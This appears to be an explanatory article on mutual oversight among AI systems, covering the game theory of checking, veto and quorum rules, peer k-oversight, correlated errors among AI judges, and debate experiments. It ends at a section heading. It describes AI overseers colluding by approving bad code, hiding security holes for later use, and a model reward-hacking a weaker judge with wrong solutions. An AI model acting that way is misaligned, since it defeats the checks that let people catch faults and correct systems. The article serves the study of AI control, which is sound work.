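# Mutual oversight among AI systems, and why its final equilibrium is hard to predict

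## What mutual oversight between AI systems is

In mutual oversight, several AI systems monitor one another and can report, block or correct what they find. Its purpose is to keep people safe from systems that nobody fully trusts. A developer often cannot check a capable AI system's work by hand because there is too much of it, it is too difficult, or the system has learned in training to make poor work look good. A second AI system can read the work as fast as the first produces it. But the second system was trained in the same kind of way and deserves no more trust, so it needs checking too, and under mutual oversight an AI system does that as well.

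Whether people end up safer depends on how the systems behave once they have adapted to one another. They might settle into a pattern where the checks catch most faults, or one where the checks are a formality, or they might never settle. Predicting which will happen is the hard part.

In mutual oversight, AI systems check one another, and none is permanently the trusted overseer. A system that checks another may itself be inspected ten minutes later. In a simpler arrangement, one trusted overseer watches one untrusted system. For example, a developer might have a small, well-understood model read everything a stronger model does, so that all the safety depends on the small model.

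Ordinary teamwork between AI systems also differs from mutual oversight. Many products split a job among several agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. For example, one agent plans, another writes code, and a third tests it. Their developer wants them to cooperate as much as possible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures of such groups by what the agents were meant to do. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to work together, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in a setting where people did not want them to, such as a market. Miscoordination is the main risk for a coding team. In mutual oversight, collusion is a risk too, because a tester can cooperate with another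 agent by approving its bad code. The distinction between teamwork and oversight is blurred in practice, since the tester in a coding team already does a small amount of oversight. The report notes that a growing number of proposals for safer AI are implicitly multi-agent, although most research on AI safety still studies one system at a time.

### Observe, judge, report, sanction

Every version of mutual oversight follows the same loop. Suppose system B writes an update for a company's payroll software and system A reviews it.

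To oversee B, A first needs some way to observe what B did, and its access can be more or less complete. A might see only the finished update, or it might also see a log of every command B ran, B's written reasoning, or the numerical activity inside B's network, so far as anyone can interpret it. If A sees only the finished update, it cannot tell whether B copied the payroll records somewhere else while making it.

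Next A has to judge what it has seen, which takes competence. It must tell a fault from a choice that is merely odd, and it can mistake either for the other. The best argument for AI overseers over human ones is that they may be better at this. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, writes in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* that AI systems may notice some security vulnerabilities much more easily than people do, and that these are probably the ones to worry about most.

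Then A has to report its judgement, and it needs a motive to do so. An AI system's motive is initially whatever its training rewarded. If training rewards A as much for a quick approval as for an accurate one, it gives A no incentive to be accurate, however good A's judgement is.

The last step is the sanction, which is any penalty for B once A has found a fault, such as lost reward, lost access or retraining. Someone must have the power to impose it. A may hold that power itself, for instance if no update can go live without its approval, or it may only inform people who then decide. James Madison wrote in *The Federalist 51*, a February 1788 essay defending the proposed United States Constitution, that the great security lay in giving the officers of each branch of government the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. But he feared that an executive with an absolute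 veto might not use it firmly enough on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. An AI overseer that can shut down other AI systems raises the same worry, and it may also act on false alarms.

All four steps have to work at once. An overseer with access, competence and motive but no power to back its findings produces a log that nobody acts on. The steps also form a feedback loop, because a sanction changes what B does next time, which changes what A finds and how much A's checking is worth. This feedback is why we need to ask where the arrangement ends up.

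### Chains, rings and courtrooms

Designers can connect overseers in three basic ways. In a chain, each system checks the one below it. Companies handle expense claims this way: an employee files a claim, a manager approves it, and an auditor samples the manager's approvals. A chain makes it clear who answers for what, but the top system either goes unchecked or answers to people, who see little beyond what the systems below pass up. A chain is also only partly mutual, because the systems in the middle both check and are checked, but no system checks the one above it.

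AI systems that oversee one another can be arranged in a ring, like pupils who each pass their test to the left for marking. Each pupil marks one test and has one marked, and nobody is at the top. If only two pupils swap tests, each has an obvious reason to mark generously. A longer ring weakens that reason, since the pupil who marks your test is not the one whose test you mark. In a network, several peers check each member. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann sketched such a network, "a mutually-watching system of watchers", for detecting attacks with advanced nanotechnology. It would take immediate physical action against any watcher that malfunctioned. They made secure computers a precondition, which also applies to AI, because a ring of overseers is worth little if one member can rewrite another's reports.

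The remaining layout puts opponents before a judge, as a trial does. Each lawyer looks for flaws in the other side's case, and a jury that could not have investigated the matter itself decides between them. The best-known AI design of this type is debate, in which two systems argue against each other and a person or a weaker system picks the winner. Its appeal is that the judge can be less able than the debaters. Karnofsky illustrates this with a comparison from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company must hire an adult to run it, and some of the applicants are manipulative. If the applicants criticise one another, the child may only need to verify simple facts to find the best one. But Karnofsky is unsure whether the child could find out the truth when one applicant accuses another of lying and the second denies it.

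### From the separation of powers to AI systems

Supporters of mutual oversight take constitutional government as their model and quote Madison's essay, whose most famous line is "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Madison argued that written limits on each branch would not hold by themselves, so the branches had to keep one another in place, and each needed a will of its own to do so. The members of one branch should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and should not depend on them for their pay. Applied to AI, this would mean that no system trains, selects or rewards its own overseer. Madison also expected the branches to be unequal, so he proposed dividing the strongest, the legislature, into two houses elected in different ways and with as little connection as their common work allowed.

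Madison, however, considered "a dependence on the people" the primary control on government and called the mutual checks "auxiliary precautions". The Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the long-term effects of technology, has twice quoted his passage about men and angels in writing about AI, at the head of the paper by Peterson and colleagues and in its book *Gaming the Future*. Both quotations stop one sentence before he ranks the two controls. The omission matters because voters can remove a government, and it is an open question what would serve the same function as voters if AI systems became much more capable than the people they serve.

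In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler observed that institutions control institutions and suggested that AI systems could control AI systems in the same way. *Welcome New Players*, the chapter on AI in the Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, builds on this idea. It treats civilisation as a framework in which many parties with different goals make requests of one another and hold each other in check, and it proposes admitting AI systems to that framework instead of trying to build a single dominant system with the right values. One reason is that even the prospect of a dominant system would be dangerous, because a nuclear power that believed a rival was about to get one would have grounds to strike first. Another is the precedent of the American Constitution, whose framers aimed to avoid tyranny rather than build the best conceivable government, and accepted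 slowness and friction as a result. The chapter's optimism depends on each party remaining small compared with all the others combined, because a party nearly as large as the rest of the world no longer needs the framework.

Karnofsky came to the idea from the practical problem of training. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) draws on conversations with Cotra, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman to set out the strategies open to a developer with little time left. His shorter *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls one of the main hopes "AI checks and balances". AI systems would criticise each other's plans, examine each other's internal workings for signs of unintended aims, and audit each other's behaviour at random. The auditors would earn reward for different things than the systems they audit. For example, some systems could earn reward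 only for finding and patching security holes. A system with other aims might not report a hole in case it became useful later, but it has much less to gain from hiding it if it scores badly unless it reveals holes and competes with others looking for the same ones.

A bolder variant has since come up in online discussions of AI safety. Separate organisations would build a handful of very powerful systems, designed and trained separately, and each system would audit the others. No system could take a significant step on its own authority.

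All these versions require less than a single AI system that reliably does the right thing. Nobody yet knows how to build such a system, and success would be hard to confirm, because a system that behaves well and one that is good at appearing to behave well may look identical in tests. Mutual oversight relies on several flawed systems with different flaws. If one goes wrong, the others need only be sound enough on that occasion to notice and act. People already live under similar arrangements, which don't require every judge or accountant to be morally perfect.

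*Response to Holden's alignment plan* objects that Karnofsky's tools resemble those people have used to build human institutions, and that few such institutions have reduced existential risk rather than increased it. This is a strong objection to treating the American Constitution as proof that the approach works. It is less decisive against the proposal itself, because a developer can choose an AI overseer's rewards, copy it, and test it on thousands of planted faults, none of which is possible with a politician. Other differences between AI systems and politicians favour the critics. Constitutional checks work partly because politicians have limited means of conspiring, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, expects sufficiently capable systems to coordinate so well that they would act as one. Foresight Institute authors concede part of this, writing that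 agents that can read and verify each other's source code might cooperate where people could not, and might cooperate better than people do.

### A game between a worker and an overseer

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what the others choose. The parties are called players. A strategy is a player's plan for what to do, and a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. For an AI system in training, the payoff is the reward.

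In a single act of oversight, a worker system either does a job properly or cuts corners, and an overseer either checks the job or skips the check. As an illustration, suppose the worker gets 1 point for a proper job. Cutting corners saves effort, so it gets 3 points if the overseer doesn't check, but a sanction leaves it with −3 if the overseer does. The overseer loses 1 point by checking and gains 4 if it catches the worker cutting corners, for a net gain of 3.

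| | Overseer checks | Overseer skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker does the job properly** | worker 1, overseer −1 | worker 1, overseer 0 |
| **Worker cuts corners** | worker −3, overseer 3 | worker 3, overseer 0 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the overseer skips the check, the worker's best response is to cut corners, which gives it a payoff of 3 instead of 1. If the worker cuts corners, the overseer's best response is to check. If the overseer checks, the worker's best response is to do the job properly. But if the worker does the job properly, checking is a waste, so the overseer's best response is to skip it, and the cycle repeats.

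In a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. None of the four boxes in the table is an equilibrium. But Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, which means choosing among their options with fixed probabilities.

To find the mixed equilibrium, let *q* be the probability that the overseer checks. Cutting corners then earns the worker −3*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 6*q* on average. A proper job earns 1, so the two choices earn the same when *q* is 1/3. Let *p* be the probability that the worker cuts corners. Checking then earns the overseer 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 on average. Skipping the check earns 0, so these two choices earn the same when *p* is 1/4. At these values neither player can do better by changing, so in equilibrium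 the worker cuts corners on a quarter of its jobs and the overseer checks a third of all jobs. An equilibrium need not be safe, and in this one, one job in six (1/4 × 2/3) contains a fault that nobody catches.

It can also respond unexpectedly to reform. Suppose the developer makes the sanction harsher, so that a worker caught cutting corners gets −9 instead of −3. The worker still cuts corners on a quarter of its jobs, because that rate depends only on the overseer's payoffs. But the overseer checks only a sixth of jobs instead of a third, so uncaught faults rise from about 17 to about 21 per cent of jobs. By contrast, raising the overseer's net payoff for a catch from 3 to 7 halves the corner-cutting to one job in eight. These results hold only at the equilibrium. If two systems have not reached it, a harsher sanction could reduce corner-cutting, as most people would expect.

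Under mutual oversight, each system does its own work and checks the other's. It chooses between two ways of working and two ways of checking, so it has four strategies instead of two, and a pair of systems has sixteen combinations. If the systems meet repeatedly, each can also base its strictness on how strictly the other treated it. Such repeated games often have many equilibria.

An AI system doesn't need to solve such equations to play. In training, a developer runs the system many times, scores what it does and adjusts it so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The probabilities *p* and *q* are then how often each behaviour occurs, and they change as training goes on. For systems that learn, the "final equilibrium" is the state, if there is one, in which further learning no longer changes how they treat one another.

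That state need not be a Nash equilibrium. The two systems in the example might circle around a quarter and a third without reaching them; Hammond and colleagues list cyclic behaviour among the hazards of systems that adapt to one another. Learning can also stop too early. An overseer that has stopped checking never receives the reward for catching the worker, so it gets no signal to start again, even if the worker cuts corners on every job and checking would be well rewarded. The state is also final only while the rewards and the systems stay the same. A developer that replaces its models several times a year may restart the learning before it settles.

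## Requiring several systems to agree before acting

In the game between the worker and the overseer, a job went ahead whether or not the overseer checked it. Under a stricter arrangement, no important action goes ahead until several systems have agreed to it. People already do this where one bad decision would do great harm. Two officers must turn separate keys to launch a Minuteman nuclear missile, and the key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. Banks use a milder version, in which one employee enters a payment and another must approve it before any money moves.

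### Proposing, approving and disagreeing

Such a design must specify who may propose an action, who must approve it, and what happens when they disagree. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes the usual division of roles among AI agents that handle digital money. One agent proposes a transaction, a second assesses its risk, and a third carries it out. Irreversible transactions require a quorum, a set minimum number of approvals.

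*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) gives a formal rule for handling disagreements among overseers. A proposal fails if any overseer with a veto rejects it or if rejections reach a threshold. It passes if neither happens and enough overseers approve. Otherwise it is escalated, for instance to a person. Suppose five overseers review a change to payroll software. The security overseer has a veto, any two rejections defeat the change, and approval requires all five. If four approve and one without a veto rejects it, the change goes to a person. Riskier changes require a larger quorum.

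A veto protects people only when doing nothing is safe. If every overseer had to agree before a company could disconnect a malfunctioning system, one faulty overseer could keep it running. It makes sense to require many approvals to take a dangerous action but few to stop one.

Adding agents divides control only if it raises the number that must act together. If a company gives three agents full access to its bank account, any one of them can empty it. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a method for measuring what a system of agents has the power to do, therefore looks for the smallest groups that can carry out an action on their own. A design that requires several agents to agree can still fail in use. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a warning that divided control breaks down when agents can route approvals through one another. Mutual oversight is especially vulnerable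 to this because the same systems both propose and approve actions. If A needs B's approval for a payment and B delegates the decision back to A, the log will show two approvals even though only A made a decision.

### Peer k-oversight

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) defines a measure of how many systems have to go wrong before decisions taken in sequence lead to harm. A decision process has peer *k*-oversight if each harmful outcome it can reach has at least *k* agents responsible for it. An agent is responsible if, at some point on the way to the harm, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the other agents did.

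Mohsen and Naumov give an example with three factories and three lakes, A, B and C. Each factory must dump its waste into one of two lakes: factory 1 into A or B, factory 2 into B or C, and factory 3 into A or C. If two factories choose the same lake, its fish die, which is the harm to avoid. The factories choose in order. If factory 1 picks A, factory 2 picks B and factory 3 picks A, then factory 3 is responsible, because it could have saved all the fish by picking C. But if factory 1 picks A and factory 2 picks C, the fish in one lake die whatever factory 3 does, so factory 3 is not responsible. Factory 2 is not responsible either, because it could not have guaranteed safety: if it had picked B, factory 3 might still have picked A. Nobody is responsible for this outcome, and Mohsen and Naumov call such a case a responsibility gap.

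Giving one company control of factories 2 and 3 closes the gap. Whatever factory 1 does, that company can send the remaining waste to the two unused lakes, so it is responsible whenever fish die. The process now has one-oversight. No division of control can give it two-oversight, because one wrong choice at factory 2 makes the harm certain, and only the agent that controls factory 2 can prevent that choice.

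A larger version has more room for error. Six factories choose in order, four of them border each lake, and the fish in a lake die only if all four dump there. Factories 4, 5 and 6 have the same choices of lake as factories 1, 2 and 3. Suppose one AI agent runs factories 1 and 4, a second runs 2 and 5, and a third runs 3 and 6. After three factories have dumped, either each lake has one load or one lake has two. If each has one, no lake can reach four, because only two of the remaining factories border any given lake. If one lake has two, its fish die only if both of the remaining factories beside it dump there too. Different agents control those two factories, and either could prevent the harm by choosing its other lake, so the process has two-oversight.

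Two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and (*k*+1)-oversight protects against *k* agents that collude. If *k* agents collude to cause harm, at least one of the *k*+1 responsible agents is outside their group. That agent has a strategy that prevents the harm whatever the colluders do, so the harm happens only if the agent doesn't use it. With only *k*-oversight, all the responsible agents might be colluders.

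Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of control gives *k*-oversight, then some division among only *k* agents does too. In the six-factory case, two agents are enough if one runs factories 1 to 3 and the other runs 4 to 6. Each can spread its own three loads over the three lakes, and then no lake receives more than three in total.

The general proof assigns every point in the process a level, which is 0 once harm is certain and otherwise roughly the number of wrong choices left before harm becomes certain. No single choice lowers the level by more than one, and at every point at least one choice does not lower it. Agent 1 makes all the decisions at level 1, agent 2 all those at level 2, and so on up to *k*. A process that starts at level *k* or above can reach harm only by passing through all these levels, and each agent can stop it at its own level by refusing any choice that lowers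 the level.

They also give an algorithm that finds such a division, or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the process. But the process itself may be too large for the algorithm to be practical. Six factories with two choices each already produce 64 possible sequences, and nobody can list every sequence of actions open to an agent that writes software.

Majority voting does not satisfy this definition. If three agents vote by secret ballot on whether to kill a cat and all three vote to kill it, none is responsible in this sense, because changing any one vote would not have saved the cat. If killing the cat required all three to agree, each could stop it, and the process would have three-oversight. The definition therefore favours vetoes, but it covers only what agents are able to do. It assumes that a responsible agent can follow the process, knows which outcomes are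 harmful and wants to prevent them. Even an honest overseer will approve a harmful outcome if it does not recognise the harm.

### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose each overseer misses 10 per cent of harmful acts and any one of them can veto an act. A harmful act then gets through only if all of them miss it. If their errors are independent, so that a miss by one does not make a miss by another more likely, three overseers will all miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, of harmful acts.

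Now suppose that 5 per cent of harmful acts fall in a blind spot that all three systems share, perhaps because their training data presented a certain kind of fraud as normal business. Each still misses 10 per cent overall, so each misses about 5.3 per cent of the acts outside the blind spot. All three miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5.01 per cent of harmful acts, which is fifty times the figure for independent errors. Adding more overseers with the same blind spot can only reduce the last 0.01 of a percentage point. The overseers can share a blind spot without colluding, and better incentives would not remove it. About 5 per cent of harmful acts would still get through in an equilibrium where every overseer checked every act as well as it could.

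The same arithmetic applies to any set of layered safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single safeguard, if the failures always coincide.

Vetoes also block some harmless acts, because overseers raise false alarms. If each of ten overseers independently objects to 2 per cent of harmless acts, all ten will approve about 82 per cent of them (0.98¹⁰) and the other 18 per cent will be blocked. A company whose agents propose 10,000 harmless acts a day would have to review about 1,800 of them by hand or give them up. The table compares several rules under the same assumptions.

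| Rule | Harmful acts missed, independent errors | Harmful acts missed, 5% shared blind spot | Harmless acts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Three overseers, any one can veto | 0.1% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Three overseers, majority decides | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Ten overseers, any one can veto | almost none | 5.0% | 18.3% |
| Ten overseers, two objections block | almost none | 5.0% | 1.6% |

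Requiring two objections instead of one removes most of the false alarms and lets through almost no additional harm, but no overseer can then stop an act alone. If nine of the ten collude or are mistaken, the tenth cannot block the act, and the process no longer has even one-oversight. When overseers share errors, their vetoes block fewer harmless acts but also miss more harmful ones. If all ten raised their false alarms on the same harmless acts, they would block only 2 per cent of all harmless acts.

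Real overseers can be much worse than these examples assume. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to judge whether AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs was valid. Most models accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2 per cent. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 models objected caught 30.9 per cent and still accepted 95.5 per cent of the valid feedback, but choosing that threshold required feedback that people had already labelled. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5 per cent by itself, but it also rejected about one valid item in six. These models are now old, and newer ones may be less agreeable. The result still shows that letting a minority veto works better than a majority vote when overseers lean towards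 approval, and that neither rule makes up for overseers that rarely object.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. In one collection of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for guessing.

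Researchers often summarise the overlap in judges' errors as a number of effective votes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ* (0 if their errors are independent, 1 if they always coincide), the panel provides about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. As the panel grows, this number rises towards a limit of 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand judges provide no more information than 2.5 independent ones.

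*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation among the models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8 per cent.

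The 5.1 per cent of items that every judge got wrong is close to the blind spot in the calculation above, but it does not estimate how many harmful acts AI overseers would all miss. The items came from a collection in which people often disagree, and "wrong" meant departing from the majority of 100 human annotators. Some of the shared errors were probably reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Differences in difficulty, which Kohli measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

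An overseer is also likely to accept another system's mistake if it would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this bias extends beyond a judge's own family. They measured how similar pairs of models were in their mistakes, then had nine models judge the written answers of others. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The link was weaker but still present after accounting for the judged models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The experiment cannot show that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less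 similar to its judge without also changing its abilities.

### Are different developers different enough?

Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that choosing overseers from different companies, with different designs, helps a little. Two models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points in the collection of 71 models and 7 points in the larger one. Sharing an architecture, the basic layout of the network, added about 8 points in the larger collection. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their companies and architectures differed. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. Their preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a different architecture may not reverse it.

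Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested the reply more directly, and with much newer models, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, each judged which of two answers was better in 400 cases. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Across all six leading models tested, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, while pairs of Google's Gemini models had 0.40. On 300 cases from a dataset about safety, the three rivals were right 71 per cent of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68 per cent.

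Using a different kind of judge does not guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. A decision model from a second vendor also shared errors with the language models on most of the tests, although two products are weak evidence about the whole class.

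However, some evidence suggests that AI systems do not all judge alike. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers to questions about office documents. Gemini and Claude gave opposite verdicts 22 per cent of the time, and the third judge often had to break a tie. But judges can disagree because one is stricter, and still miss the same serious faults. Safety depends on how often they are wrong together, which disagreement rates do not measure.

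Mixing strong models with weak ones offers a more promising kind of diversity. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small models that anyone can download. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. On the safety cases, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 71 per cent of the time, 3 percentage points more than the three rivals' vote. On the general cases it did slightly worse, at 91.5 per cent against their 93.3. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so giving each a veto would probably block many harmless acts.

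A developer also cannot certify a panel of judges by measuring the average correlation between their votes once. Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers on one-fifth of their cases to imitate a weakness shared by only some of the judges. The correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent, but the panel's most confident verdicts became less accurate. To find such a weakness, a developer needs cases with answers that people already trust, about 100 for the methods in that experiment. Such cases are hardest to get for work that people cannot check themselves.

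## Rewarding systems for exposing each other's faults

A veto protects people only if the overseer has a reason to use it, and in the earlier game the overseer often had little reason even to check. Several designs change the rewards so that each system does best by exposing another's mistakes.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game. Two players each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge picks the player that gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. A debater that finds a flaw in its opponent's answer therefore gains by pointing it out, and the developer doesn't have to set a separate reward for catching faults.

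"AI safety via debate" includes an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of objections and replies, not everything that could be said about the two places. If both debaters play well, that is enough to decide on, because either would have used a stronger objection if it had one.

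The design depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium. Training must also reach such an equilibrium and stay there. It might not stay, because debaters that have learned to be honest could forget how to answer dishonest arguments and then lose to the next one.

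They support their optimism with a result from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. A judge that can only do short calculations could watch a perfectly played debate and settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, Alice might state how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many are in the lower and upper halves of that range. If her total is wrong, so is at least one of the halves, and her opponent Bob picks it. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 30 rounds a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

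In the first experiment in "AI safety via debate", the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. But the debaters could only reveal real pixels, whereas a debater that uses words can make things up.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

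Bob can win the argument about primes because he can tell which half of the range Alice has miscounted. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where he can't locate the error. The debate is about a huge number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters can quickly check that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime anyway. She divides the candidates for its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one, so he has to guess. Lying is then easier than refuting the lie, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. It had already arisen in earlier experiments.

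A developer could avoid the problem by making debaters write out their whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives such a protocol, in which an honest debater can win with limited computation. For a large program, however, the debater would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what Bob has to do. Alice, now called the prover, still divides the question into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. Alice then picks a claim to examine further and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward in proportion to his error. This repeats with smaller and smaller claims, until human judgement settles the last one.

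In the example of the huge number, Bob can answer that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is then certain that Alice's overall argument fails, but he gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever claim she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that claim's range into ten again, his error falls to 1 point, so she earns very little from a flaw that she can't locate herself.

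Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can divide the problem into claims it knows the answers to and its argument is stable. In a stable argument, small doubts about the claims create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong, for some fixed number *ρ*. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a *ρ* of 4, so a 5 per cent chance of a fatal flaw in each study creates at most a 20 per cent chance that the claim is wrong. A proof with ten steps has a *ρ* of 10, because one bad step invalidates the proof. An honest prover whose only arguments are too unstable loses even when it is right, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good work.

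They also prove that for every dishonest prover, there is an estimator with comparable computation that stops it from profiting. But the bound on the estimator's computation grows very quickly with the number of claims at each step, with a factor of 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The reward they guarantee to an honest prover can also be tiny. With a *ρ* of 4 and five levels of division, it is 1/4,096 on a scale from −1 to 1, which could easily be too small to distinguish from noise in training.

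The conclusion about training applies to Stackelberg equilibria, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then gives its best response. In every such equilibrium, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly, provided it can nearly always find a stable argument that it understands. The theorem does not prove that any particular training run will reach one. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error that came from the definition of stability. The current version corrects it.

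### Debate in practice

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions without access to the correct answers. In ordinary training, the judge's approval was the only reward. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge approved. In debate training, the model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

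With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the solver's accuracy no longer fell after its peak. The peak rose only from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. But Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, even against correct solutions, because a zero-sum reward favours whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true.

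Debate can also help a judge that receives no further training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose answers to programming problems and visual puzzles, and a weaker model judge whether they were correct. They compared a debate between the proposer and a critic with a version in which the proposer defended its answer unopposed. In three of the five pairings of models, the critic made judges substantially better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two, it made no measurable difference.

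Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits the evidence on shared errors, since a critic that misses the same faults as the judge adds little. Further rounds of rebuttal made no difference. Most of the benefit came from one independent critique, which takes less computation than a full debate.

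People may gain more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A single adviser arguing for one of the statements produced no improvement. This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but the final accuracy was only 7.6 percentage points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

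Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall could be chance. Weighted voting among several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but Carro and colleagues found no significant gain for panels of AI judges. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. This is a bad sign for arrangements in which AI systems both argue the two sides and judge them.

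### When the overseer is weaker

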